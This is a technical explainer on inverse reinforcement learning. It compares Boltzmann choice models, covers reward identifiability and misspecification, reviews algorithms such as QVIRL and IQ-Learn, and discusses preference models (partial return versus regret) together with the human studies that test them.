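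A small chance of a large reward can dominate the trajectory model's prediction. For example, a gamble with a 1% chance of +10 and a 99% chance of −2 has an average reward of −1.88. The action models predict that she takes it 13% of the time, while the trajectory model predicts 99.5%. The trajectory model's optimism increases if we assume the person is more rational. For the original gamble, the value it implies rises from 1.33 at β = 1 to 1.86 at β = 5, and approaches 2, the best possible outcome, as β goes to infinity.

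In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) explains this optimism as an assumption that the person has some control over chance, with a penalty that depends on how far she changes the true probabilities. The trajectory model predicts that 98% of the walker's gambles will win, since winning has a weight of ½e² and losing only ½e⁻². A coin with these odds would give her an average return of 1.93. The penalty for changing the odds from 50% to 98% is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is 0.60. Subtracting it leaves the value of 1.33.

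Ziebart and colleagues originally derived the chance-weighted formula as an approximation. They imagined that every chance outcome was settled in advance, which makes the task deterministic. They then applied the trajectory model to each possible set of outcomes and averaged the results. In the gamble, the walker would bet 88% of the time when the bet was going to win and 12% of the time when it was going to lose, which averages to 50%.

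That calculation is usually intractable, so they assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that the sum of the weights is the same however chance turns out. Here the sum is 1 + e² = 8.4 if the coin is going to win and 1 + e⁻² = 1.1 if it is going to lose, so the approximation is poor. Even the exact calculation is odd, because the walker responds to a coin she hasn't yet tossed.

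Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) correct this in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. They argue that future states cannot influence earlier actions, so a model should condition each action only on what the person knows when she takes it. Maximising causal entropy satisfies this condition, and the resulting soft Bellman equation takes an ordinary average over the next states. The gamble is then worth 0, and she takes it half the time. They also prove that, when states are revealed one at a time, their model has the smallest worst-case prediction loss of any model that uses the same information, a guarantee the 2008 approach lacks.

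Levine derives the same equation by fixing the transition probabilities and letting the person change only her policy. She still maximises her expected reward plus the entropy of her actions, but she can no longer change the coin's odds.

The correction matters most when an action is risky. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* simplifies an example from Ziebart's 2010 thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, in which a shortcut may lead to a very low reward. The trajectory model predicts that people will often take such shortcuts. When they don't, a learner that uses this model tends to underestimate the reward at the end of the shortcut or overestimate the reward of the longer route.

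### When the soft version matches the trajectory model

From a given starting state, the soft version and the trajectory model agree for every reward function if transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting. If either condition fails, they may still agree in particular cases, such as when all outcomes of a gamble are equally good.

To see why, write V(s) for the soft value of a state, as before. The Boltzmann rule for the soft version then becomes

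π(a given s) = exp(β × (Qsoft(s, a) − V(s))).

Without chance or discounting, Qsoft(s, a) is r(s, a) + V(s′), where s′ is the state that the action leads to. Therefore

log π(a given s) = β × (r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)).

The log probability of a trajectory is the sum of these terms over its steps. The value of each state along the way appears once with a plus sign, when the person arrives, and once with a minus sign, when she leaves, so the two cancel. The final state has a value of 0, which leaves only the rewards and the value of the starting state s₀:

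P(ξ) = exp(β × r(ξ)) / exp(β × V(s₀)).

The denominator is the same for every trajectory from s₀, so this is the trajectory model. The *Primer* proves the same result. The starting state has to be fixed because, if it is random, the trajectory model also makes good starting states more likely than they really are.

Chance prevents the cancellation because Qsoft contains the average value of the possible next states, while the trajectory passes through only one of them.

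Discounting prevents the values from cancelling even when nothing is random. Qsoft(s, a) is then r(s, a) + γV(s′), so one step adds γV(s′) to the trajectory's log probability and the next subtracts V(s′). A difference of (1 − γ)V(s′) remains at every step. The values cancel again if we multiply the log probability of the action at step t by γ^t, counting the first step as 0. The *Primer* does this and calls the result a discounted likelihood. Multiplying a log probability by γ^t raises the probability to the power γ^t, which pushes the probabilities of later actions towards 1. The likelihoods of all the possible trajectories then no longer add up to 1, so they don't describe how often the person takes each one.

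In the discounted trajectory model, P(ξ) is proportional to exp(β × discounted return). By step t, the person can no longer change her earlier rewards, and the exponent contains her remaining return, discounted from step t, multiplied by βγ^t. She therefore chooses at step t as though her rationality coefficient were βγ^t, so her choices become noisier over time. In the soft version, the coefficient is β at every step.

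Suppose γ = 0.9 and the walker repeatedly chooses between rewards of 1 and 0, with no effect on what happens next. The soft version predicts that she takes the better option 73% of the time at every step. The trajectory model predicts 73% at step 0, 59% at step 10 and 53% at step 20. If she takes the better option 73% of the time at every step, a learner that assumes the trajectory model will infer a reward difference of 1 from her choices at step 0 and 8.2 from her choices at step 20. Starting the recording later renumbers the steps, so it also changes the inferred reward.

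Discounting also affects the junction in the first task. If every route has a return of 0 and γ stays at 0.9, the trajectory model still gives the road a third of the walks. The soft version now gives it 35%, because it discounts the log 2 that the second footpath adds.

Levine treats discounting as a chance of stopping. At each step the task continues with probability γ and otherwise moves to a final state with no further reward. He notes that this makes it trivial to add the discount factor to the soft Bellman equation. The resulting equation is right for the soft version, but it doesn't restore the match with the trajectory model, because whether the task continues is now random. If an action leads to a reward of 2 at the next step with γ = 0.9, the soft version values it at 1.8, while the trajectory model values it at 1.91. If the next reward is −2, the values are −1.8 and −1.51. The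 trajectory model's values are optimistic because it gives too much weight to continuing when the next reward is positive and to stopping when it is negative.

Papers often equate the two models without stating these conditions. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) begins with trajectory probabilities proportional to the exponential of discounted return, then says the soft policy produces these probabilities in a task with random transitions. Laidlaw and Dragan also equate the two models in a setting with discounting and random transitions.

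The gamble is a counterexample to this. Their formula has no separate factor for chance, so it makes a win e⁴ (about 55) times as likely as a loss, even though a fair coin makes the two equally likely under every policy. The error doesn't undermine Laidlaw and Dragan's main criticism, that the usual model cannot use a person's past actions to improve its predictions when the reward and current state are known. The soft policy they go on to use does have this limitation.

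Ramachandran and Amir's method scores actions by Q*, but Jeon and colleagues describe it as an exact instance of their own formalism, in which a demonstration is a choice among trajectories. The two models can give different probabilities even without chance or discounting, as in the example of the three routes home. The formula that introduces a method is therefore an unreliable guide to its choice model, and it is safer to check how the algorithm computes the value of the next state.

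## Which rewards can be recovered from Q-based choices

Even a learner that assumes the right version of the action model can't recover the whole reward from a person's choices. Suppose it knows exactly how often the walker takes each action in each state, as well as the transition probabilities, the discount factor γ and her β. Very different rewards would still fit this information, and watching more of her walks wouldn't rule any of them out. Researchers call this the problem of identifiability.

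### What unlimited data fix

In the Q* version, the log of an action's probability equals β × Q*(s, a) minus an amount that is the same for every action in the state. The learner can remove that amount by comparing each action with the most common one, which leaves the advantage:

A(s, a) = (1/β) × (log π(a given s) − log of the largest action probability in s).

With β = 1, the walker takes the path 73% of the time and the road 27%, so the road has an advantage of log(0.27/0.73), or about −1. At the stream, wading has an advantage of −2.

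Her choices carry no information about how good it is to be in a state, because adding the same number to every Q-value there leaves the probabilities unchanged. The learner can therefore take any function V that gives each state a number, and propose the reward

r(s, a) = A(s, a) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

To check that this reward fits, suppose V gives the right value for every next state. Then action a has value r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], which equals A(s, a) + V(s). The best action has an advantage of 0, so the state has value V(s), as we supposed. The advantages match the observed ones, so the model predicts her choices correctly. Conversely, every reward has an optimal value function, so every reward that fits her choices has this form.

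The soft version works the same way. Its rule is π(a given s) = exp(β × (Qsoft(s, a) − V(s))), so (1/β) log π takes the place of the advantage:

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a given s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for every value function V, exactly one reward produces both V and the observed policy. They also count how many numbers the policy leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The n missing numbers are the values of the states.

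Two rewards that fit the same choices differ by h(s) − γ E[h(s′)], where h is the difference between their value functions. Adding a term of this form is called potential shaping. The added terms cancel along a trajectory, except for h at the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and preserves the ranking of policies.

For the walker, setting V to her actual values (3 at the fork, 5 at the meadow and 1 at the stream) recovers the original rewards. Setting V to 0 everywhere gives −1 for the road, −2 for wading and 0 for everything else, including the meadow. Keeping her actual values but changing the meadow's to −10 gives a reward under which she loathes the meadow and setting off down the path is worth 7.5 in itself. All three rewards predict the same choices, so we cannot tell from her choices whether she likes meadows, however many walks we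 observe.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, let the reward depend on the next state as well. They prove that the Q* and soft versions leave exactly the same ambiguity, namely potential shaping and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible next states while keeping its average, for example by adding 1 for arriving at the meadow and subtracting 1 for arriving at the stream. If the reward depends only on the state and action, as in the formulas above, only shaping remains. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for the soft version to general state and action spaces, where the reward is also undetermined wherever the person has no chance of going.

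A walker who never slipped would reveal even less, because she would always take the path no matter how much worse the road was. The real walker takes the road on 27% of her walks, so the learner can work out how much worse it is, provided that her slips follow the Boltzmann rule.

### Using the reward in a new environment

Potential shaping is harmless while the environment stays the same, but it can mislead a learner when the environment changes. Both rewards fit her summer walks perfectly. Suppose, though, that in winter the path always leads to the flooded stream. Under the original rewards, the path is now worth 1 and the road 2, so a robot should take the road. Under the reward with V = 0, the path and the detour are worth 0 and the road −1, so the robot would take the path.

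Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that depend on the next state. Wherever the transition probabilities have changed at all, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can have any average value in the new environment. A learner that uses such rewards therefore has no guarantee there, and its behavior depends on which of the rewards that fit the data its learning algorithm favors.

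Watching the walker in winter as well helps narrow down the reward. In winter she takes the path 27% of the time, so the log odds of taking it fall from 1 in summer to −1. The path leads to the meadow half the time in summer and never in winter, so this drop of 2 is half the difference in value between the meadow and the stream. The meadow must therefore be worth 4 more than the stream, which rules out the reward with V = 0. But if we add 10 to the value of both places and subtract 10 from the reward for setting off, the new reward still fits her choices in both seasons.

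Cao and colleagues prove that, for the soft version, observing the person in two environments determines the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough. Observing the person under two discount factors can also work. The difference is enough if a set of linear equations, one for each state and action, has only trivial solutions. This is usually true when different actions have effects that vary enough, but if two environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated probabilities can produce large errors in the reward.

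A deadline can also help the learner recover rewards if the reward for each action stays the same over time, because someone with one step left weighs the future differently from someone with ten. Cao and colleagues show that a deadline is enough in deterministic tasks if the person can stay in the starting state, she has at least one more step than she needs to reach any other state, and the learner knows the reward for the final state.

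Economists more often add an assumption. According to Rawat and Rust, they commonly assume they know the reward of one action in each state, which supplies the missing n numbers. For example, in a 2026 study of people reading serialised fiction, Lee and colleagues assumed that giving up a story brings a reward of zero. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption of this kind doesn't show up in the data, because the model still fits the observed choices perfectly. However, its predictions for a new environment can fail.

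### Reading a policy with the wrong Q-function

The learner also has to decide which version of the action model the person follows. Data from a single environment can't settle this, because any policy that gives every action some probability fits all three versions with suitable rewards. The rewards are different, though. For the same V, the Q* version gives every action in state s a higher reward than the soft version does, by

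c(s) = −(1/β) log of the largest action probability in s.

With β = 1, this is 0.11 where the person splits her choices 90/10 and 0.69 where she splits them 50/50. With k actions, it can reach (log k)/β. The on-policy version instead adds the entropy of her choice divided by β, because her average Q-value in a state must equal V(s) and the average of log π is minus the entropy. With β = 1, this adds 0.33 for a 90/10 split and 0.69 for a 50/50 split.

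Adding c(s) gives a bonus for being in states where the person is undecided. It would count as potential shaping only if every policy collected the same total bonus, for instance if she were equally undecided in every state of a task that never ends. Usually some actions lead to states where she is more undecided, so the bonus can change which policy is best.

Suppose the walker spends the night in one of two villages. The northern village has two inns, each worth 1 to her. The southern village has one inn worth 0.8 and another worth −1.4. She follows the Q* version with β = 1, so she goes north 55% of the time. There she picks each inn half the time, while in the south she picks the better one 90% of the time.

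Three learners observe these choices, and each assumes a different version. To remove the ambiguity caused by shaping, we tell them that travelling carries no penalty and that being in the northern village has a value of 1. They infer the following rewards.

| Version assumed | Each northern inn | Better southern inn | Worse southern inn | Where the best inn seems to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q* (correct) | 1.00 | 0.80 | −1.40 | North |
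| Soft | 0.31 | 0.69 | −1.50 | South |
| On-policy | 1.00 | 1.02 | −1.18 | South |

Each learned reward predicts her choices perfectly under its own version, but a robot using these rewards to book her the best inn would choose the wrong village in two of the three cases. Under the soft learner's model, a choice between two equally good inns should attract her. She goes north only slightly more often than south, so the learner assigns low rewards to the northern inns. Under the on-policy learner's model, the risk of picking the bad southern inn should put her off. She often goes south anyway, so the learner assigns a very high reward to the better inn there.

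Assuming a different β would not fix this error. For given choice probabilities, c(s) and the advantages are both proportional to 1/β, so the error stays the same size relative to the rewards. A change to the environment can reveal the error. If one northern inn closes, the soft learner predicts that the walker will go north 38% of the time, but she will still go north 55% of the time.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose she follows the soft version, and the southern inns are worth 1.2 and −1 instead. Having a choice of inns makes the north worth 1.69 to her and the south 1.31, so she goes north 60% of the time. A learner that assumes the Q* version wrongly infers that the best inn is in the north. If her choices look random because she has private reasons, she is better off in the north when she can pick an inn on arrival. A robot that has to book in advance, without knowing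 those reasons, should still book in the south.

### Which errors the learner can afford

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out in general when a wrong choice model leads to a wrong reward. They consider a learner with unlimited data that settles on a reward under which its assumed model reproduces the person's policy. They ask whether this reward must have the same optimal policies as the true one and, more strictly, whether it must rank all policies in the same order. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

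| Model assumed | When the optimal policies are right | When the whole ranking is right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | Only if the model is right | Not guaranteed even if the model is right |
| Q* | If the person's most frequent actions in each state are the optimal ones | If only β is wrong |
| Soft | If only β is wrong, and in other cases with no simple description | If only β is wrong |

Under the Q* version, the result for optimal policies holds for almost any pattern of errors, as long as the person gives every action some probability and takes the best ones most often. It holds even if she is careful at the stream and careless at the fork, so that no single β describes her. The learner will misjudge how much worse the other actions are, but it will identify the best one. The result may not apply to a person who follows the soft version, such as the traveller who usually goes north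 although the best inn is in the south.

Errors about the environment are more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that no model whose predictions are unaffected by potential shaping is robust to a wrong discount factor, except when actions have no effect on the next state. A similar theorem covers wrong transition probabilities. Both theorems apply to the Q* and soft versions.

A person with γ = 0.9 is indifferent between a meal worth 9 now and a meal worth 10 one step later. A learner that assumes γ = 0.99 infers that the later meal is worth about 9.09. If it also plans with 0.99, its two errors cancel and it correctly treats the options as equal. The errors stop cancelling if somebody corrects the discount factor, or if both meals become available now. In the second case, she prefers the second meal by 1, while the learner estimates the difference at only about 0.09.

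*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that small errors in γ or the transition probabilities are not guaranteed to have small effects, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had expected. It measures the distance between the learned and true rewards instead of asking only whether they are equivalent, and finds that the standard models are not robust to any error in γ or in the transition probabilities, however small.

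Shaping explains why a small error in the assumed discount factor can matter. If a learner assumes the factor is γ̂, it can't distinguish a reward r from r + γ̂Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state. If the true factor is γ, the added term equals ordinary shaping, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), plus a remainder of (γ̂ − γ)Φ(s′). That remainder can change which policy is best, and it can be arbitrarily large because Φ can be. For example, if γ̂ is too high by 0.01 and Φ(s′) is 1,000, the remainder is a reward of 10.

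This worst case requires a reward with enormous terms that almost cancel. A learner that considers such rewards implausible will usually do better, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold if the possible rewards are restricted. But the theorems imply that the data can't protect against the worst case. The choice of γ also deserves more care than it usually gets. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, which means that their impatience depends on how far away a reward is, and no single γ is right for someone who discounts this way.

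A preference for simple explanations is not enough to let a learner avoid these assumptions by learning the choice model from the same data as the reward. The same work describes a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner with this preference will always find degenerate solutions, such as a person with no preferences who follows a fixed rule. Experiments by Chan and colleagues in 2021 were more encouraging, finding that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the learned reward but that making the model more accurate reduces them.

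### When choices are few and biased

When the learner has only a few choices to learn from, a wrong β matters even if the person follows the Boltzmann rule. Ghosal and colleagues also tested fitting β for simulated people with systematic biases. Some were short-sighted, with a discount factor lower than the learner assumed. Others gave too much weight to the most intense moments of an experience. Each chose by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, but used values distorted by the bias, so no β would have made the learner's model correct.

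A fitted β can't correct a bias towards immediate rewards, but fitting β to choices made under known rewards still improved what the learner inferred about unknown ones. A study with real people gave similar results. Fitting β probably helps by making the learner less confident in choices that its model explains badly.

Ghosal and colleagues also argue that underestimating β is safe when a person never makes mistakes, because the true reward remains a maximum-likelihood estimate. This is too strong, because if the learner assumes a finite β, perfect choices are more likely under a reward that exaggerates the gap between the chosen option and the others than under the true reward. The learner may then get the size of the gap wrong, although it will still identify the best option.

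The person's β also affects which kind of feedback a learner should ask for. In the simulations, comparisons between two trajectories were more informative than demonstrations when β was low and less informative when it was high, even when β was the same for both kinds of feedback. A learner that overestimates β may therefore keep asking for demonstrations from someone who is bad at giving them. The paper concludes that the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons isn't always best.

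### Computing the reward

The obvious way to find a reward is to propose one, predict the person's choices from it, and compare the predictions with the person's actual choices. Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk algorithm does this with a random walk through the space of rewards that spends more time at those with higher posterior probability. Each step requires Q* for the new candidate, so the learner has to solve the planning problem again.

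Rawat and Rust describe an economists' method with a similar structure, the nested fixed point algorithm. An outer loop adjusts the reward parameters to increase the likelihood of the data, and an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for each new setting. The inner loop typically uses Newton's method, and the computation per step grows with the cube of the number of states.

Hotz and Miller (1993) found a shortcut in which the learner first estimates the choice probabilities directly from the data. In the soft version, these probabilities determine how much value comes from having options, because the average private shock for a chosen action is −(1/β) log π. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the rest of each Q-value is a weighted sum of the features the person can expect to collect later. With K features, the learner solves K + 1 sets of linear equations once to compute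 these totals, and then only has to fit the weights. The reward estimates are less precise because they inherit errors from the estimated choice probabilities.

Other methods start from the Q-function. Going from a reward to Q* requires planning, but going back takes one step, since rearranging the Bellman equation gives

r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[max Q*(s′, a′)].

The learner can therefore search for Q-values that explain the choices and then compute the reward from them. IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this with the soft Q-function and produces a single estimate of the reward.

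Choices determine only the differences between Q-values in each state, so something else has to determine their level. Rawat and Rust report Kang and colleagues' criticism that IQ-Learn enforces the Bellman equation only on average and only where the demonstrator goes, which leaves the Q-values elsewhere undetermined. Kang and colleagues' method, GLADIUS, trains one neural network for the Q-values and another for the expected value of the next state. It penalises violations of the Bellman equation and fixes the level of the Q-values by assuming that the reward of one action in each state is known.

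A Bayesian learner fixes the level with its prior. If it has unlimited data on the walker's original choices, assumes the Q* version, and uses the same zero-centred normal prior for each of the five rewards, then the most probable rewards are those with the smallest sum of squares among all that fit the choices. The learner's best estimate for the meadow is then 0.11, although the true reward is 5, and its uncertainty about that estimate comes entirely from the prior. A reader who doesn't know the prior could easily mistake this result for evidence that the walker doesn't care about meadows.

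*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) applies the Bayesian approach directly to Q*. Its method, QVIRL, represents the learner's beliefs about the Q-values as a joint normal distribution. For each state and action, a neural network gives the mean, the spread and a code that determines how strongly different Q-values are correlated. The correlations matter because the level in one state affects the Q-values in the states that lead to it. The largest of several normal variables isn't normally distributed, so the method approximates it with a normal variable. This lets it turn beliefs about Q-values into beliefs about rewards without planning. Training balances the fit to the demonstrations against the distance between these beliefs about rewards and the prior.

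QVIRL was tested on 100 random grid worlds, with five short demonstrations in each, and compared with two other methods. ValueWalk is a slower sampling method that closely approximates the exact posterior. AVRIL is an earlier fast method that keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values. The second column of the table shows how often a 90% credible interval contained the true reward of a state. The third shows how well a policy based on the average learned reward performed, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is optimal.

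| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 71 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22 |

Bajgar and colleagues also trained QVIRL on two Atari games, using only screen pixels and 20 demonstrations per game. It scored 19.7 in Pong, compared with 20.0 for IQ-Learn, and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 740. These differences are within the margin of error. Unlike IQ-Learn, QVIRL also estimates the uncertainty in the reward.

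These results show that the algorithm can recover a posterior quickly when the choice model is right. They are weaker evidence about learning from people, because the Atari demonstrations came from a trained program that chose by the Boltzmann rule, and the grid-world demonstrations were also simulated. None of the tests covers a demonstrator that follows a different version of the action model or has a different discount factor.

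Researchers have also begun to infer values from the choices of language models. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits a Boltzmann rule to 3,194 moves that gpt-oss-20b made in a text maze, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In this rule, a move's value is the value of the square it leads to, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. With activations from just before the model began to reason, the fitted values predicted 29% of moves in new states, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four directions. With activations from the end of its reasoning, they predicted 45%.

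Okcu and colleagues also read the model's scores for the four moves at intermediate points in its reasoning to find out when it settled on a move, but they inferred the values from the moves it made. These are values of states, which combine the reward in a square with the rewards the model might get afterwards. If the door moved to another wall, many of these values would change even if the rewards stayed the same. Predicting the model's behaviour in the new maze would still require separating immediate reward from future value, and its choices in one maze don't determine how to do that.

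## Preferences between segments scored by advantage

Much of reward learning relies on comparisons in which a person watches two short pieces of behaviour, called segments, and says which one she prefers. The Boltzmann rule gives the probability of each answer once the modeller has decided how to score a segment.

The usual score is the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards inside the segment. With two options the Boltzmann rule becomes a logistic function, logistic(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), so the partial-return model is

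P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(β × (partial return of σ₁ − partial return of σ₂)).

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that partial return leaves out too much. In their example, the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. One segment shows two steps towards the goal and the other two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that people will choose each half the time, although most would surely prefer the first.

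Their alternative is to score a segment by the total regret of its actions. If V*(s) is the highest Q* in state s, this total is

regret(σ) = Σ (V*(s) − Q*(s, a)) = −Σ A*(s, a).

The person then prefers σ₁ with probability logistic(β × (regret of σ₂ − regret of σ₁)). In the example, a step towards the goal has a regret of 0, while a step away has a regret of 2 because it uses one step and adds another to the journey. The segments therefore have regrets of 0 and 4, and at β = 1 the model predicts that 98% of answers will favour the first.

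The regret model extends the Q* version of the action model to comparisons. If each segment is a single action from the same state, V* cancels and the odds are the same as when a person chooses between those two actions.

Without chance, the regret of a longer segment has a simpler form. Q*(s, a) is then r(s, a) + V*(s′), so the values of the states in the middle of the segment cancel:

regret(σ) = V*(first state) − (partial return + V*(last state)).

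Regret thus combines partial return with the values of the segment's start and end states. The partial return and regret models agree if nothing is random, both segments start in the same state, and both finish the task, because the starting values cancel and the final values are 0. They can disagree badly when a segment stops early. Knox and colleagues compare a car speeding towards a wall with a car that scrapes a wall while escaping a crash. The speeding car has the higher partial return because its segment ends before the impact.

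### Good decisions and good luck

When transitions are stochastic, the simplified formula no longer equals regret, because it also includes the effect of lucky or unlucky transitions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats the simplified formula as a third preference model. The score is the change in expected return, which is the segment's partial return plus V* of its last state minus V* of its first.

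Suppose the walker compares two one-step segments that begin at the fork. In one she takes the road, and in the other she takes the path and arrives at either the meadow or the flooded stream. The table shows each model's predicted probability that she prefers the path segment, with β = 1.

| Model | Path led to the meadow | Path led to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 12% | 12% |
| Change in expected return | 95% | 27% |
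| Regret | 73% | 73% |

Under the partial-return model she prefers the road because the road's reward of 2 falls inside the segment, while the path's rewards come later. Under the second model she judges by where she ended up. Under the regret model she judges only the decision, and taking the path was the right decision even on the days when it flooded. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a close relative of the second model that scores a segment by its bootstrapped return, which is the rewards inside the segment plus the value the person expects from its last state.

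Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is asked. They also acknowledge that the regret model assumes people can recognise optimal behaviour, which will be less true where people have little expertise.

### What unlimited comparisons reveal

Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons, covering every pair of segments of a given length, determine which policies are optimal. They prove that the regret model is identifiable.

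The proof uses the fact that regret is never negative and is zero exactly when every action in a segment is optimal. Any reward that fits the comparisons must rank the segments in the same order as the true reward. The segments at the top of that ranking are the optimal ones, and together they contain every optimal action in every state. The learned reward therefore has the same optimal policies as the true one. Since the proof depends only on the ranking, it works even if the person never makes an error and the learner doesn't know the discount factor.

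This result is weaker than recovering the reward. Regret depends only on advantages, which potential shaping leaves unchanged, so these comparisons have the same ambiguity as choices under the Q* version. The reward with V = 0, which led the robot to take the flooded path in winter, would fit them perfectly. Comparisons by partial return can reveal more about the reward. If the walker judged by partial return with known β, her answers about crossing the meadow and taking the road would show that the meadow's reward is higher by 3.

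However, the partial-return model can fail to identify even the optimal policy. Knox and colleagues prove this for three situations.

The first is when the person makes no errors. Suppose a safe option returns 0, and a gamble is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. Either way, a person who judges by partial return ranks the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss, so we can't tell from her answers whether she should gamble. If she judges by regret, she prefers both gambling segments, winning and losing, to the safe one when the win is 11, and the reverse when it is 9.

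Errors help in principle, because their frequency depends on the size of the gap. But at β = 1 she would prefer the safe option to the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is 11 and once in 8,000 if it is 9. A learner would need an enormous dataset to distinguish the two values.

The same problem can arise when outcomes are deterministic. Suppose the walker can scramble straight home in one step, with a reward of −10, or follow a track home in two steps. The track is better if each of its steps has a reward of −4, and the scramble is better if each has a reward of −6. If she compares single steps by their reward, she prefers a step of the track to the scramble in both cases.

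The second situation is a task whose length depends on the agent's behaviour. Adding the same constant to every reward changes the partial returns of two equally long segments by the same amount, so it never changes a preference between them, but it can change the best policy. If each step towards a goal gives +1 instead of −1, the agent should avoid the goal forever. This failure occurs whether or not the person makes errors. The regret model avoids it because such a shift changes which actions are optimal and therefore the preferences.

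In the third situation, segments are one step long and the discount factor is unknown. The partial return is then just the immediate reward, so the comparisons contain no information about how much the person cares about future rewards.

### The delivery study

To find out how people compare segments, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants first learned to drive a delivery van around a grid, with instructions that gave the rewards in dollars. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either one ended the trip. An ordinary road square cost $1 and a brick square $2. A coin added $1 and a roadblock subtracted $1. Participants practised on small maps before seeing the 10-by-10 grid used for the study.

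Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. The researchers removed 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people, so the results describe attentive participants who understood the task.

The researchers gave each model the true rewards, fitted only their scale, and measured how well it predicted preferences not used for fitting. They also fitted a more flexible model that puts separate weights on the three parts of regret. In the table, lower loss is better, and the last column converts the loss into the probability the model assigned to a typical answer.

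| Model | Loss | Probability of a typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Three separate weights | 0.548 | 58% |

The differences per answer are small, partly because participants could say that two segments were equally good, and no model can do better than 50% on those answers. The fitted weights are more informative. Relative to a weight of 1 on partial return, they are 0.94 on the value of the last state and −0.53 on the value of the first. The regret model requires 1 and −1, and the partial-return model requires 0 and 0. So participants counted the value of the last state almost as much as the regret model assumes, but subtracted only about half the value of the first.

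The study is good evidence that people consider more than the rewards inside a segment. But the delivery task has no randomness, so regret and the change in expected return are the same there, and the study can't show whether people judge decisions or outcomes.

The researchers next hid the true rewards, learned rewards from the preferences under each model, and tested the resulting policies. Learning is harder with regret, because every candidate reward has its own V* and Q*. To avoid planning again for each candidate, they prepared a set of policies in advance and recorded how much of each reward feature every policy would collect. They then approximated the value of a state under a new candidate as the best score any of these policies would achieve from that state.

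The researchers scored policies on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is optimal. With the first 1,437 preferences, the regret learner scored 0.999 and the partial-return learner scored −12.7. They then collected more comparisons specifically to help the partial-return learner, including segments in which the trip ended before the third step. With all the data, both learners were near-optimal. When the researchers split the data into small training sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret learner reached near-optimal performance more often.

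Removing only the segments that ended early brought the partial-return learner back to −12.7. Its failure therefore came from the constant that equal-length comparisons leave undetermined. Segments that end early help because the learner fixes the reward after the end at 0, which gives the other rewards a reference point. This assumes that the person also values the time after a task at 0, which she may not if she could use it for something else.

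*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites these findings as a reason to have simulated people compare full trajectories by return instead of short segments by partial return.

### Teaching people to fit the model

If people don't judge by the model a learner assumes, one can change the model or try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people judge in similar grid worlds. They showed some participants each segment's partial return or regret, trained others to calculate it, and changed only the question for a third group. To encourage judgements by partial return they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and for regret they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

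The table compares each group with a control group that had no such help. "Yes" in the third column means a statistically significant shift towards the intended model. The last column gives the researchers' own interpretation of how often the learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour.

| Intervention | Intended model | Answers shifted? | Better learned rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
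| Showing the score | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | No | Yes |
| Changing the question | Partial return | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing the score requires already knowing the reward, so it is useful only for demonstrating that people's answers can change. Training is more practical, but those experiments had 10 people per group, and the experiment on wording had 9. Effects that were not significant may be too small for such samples to detect.

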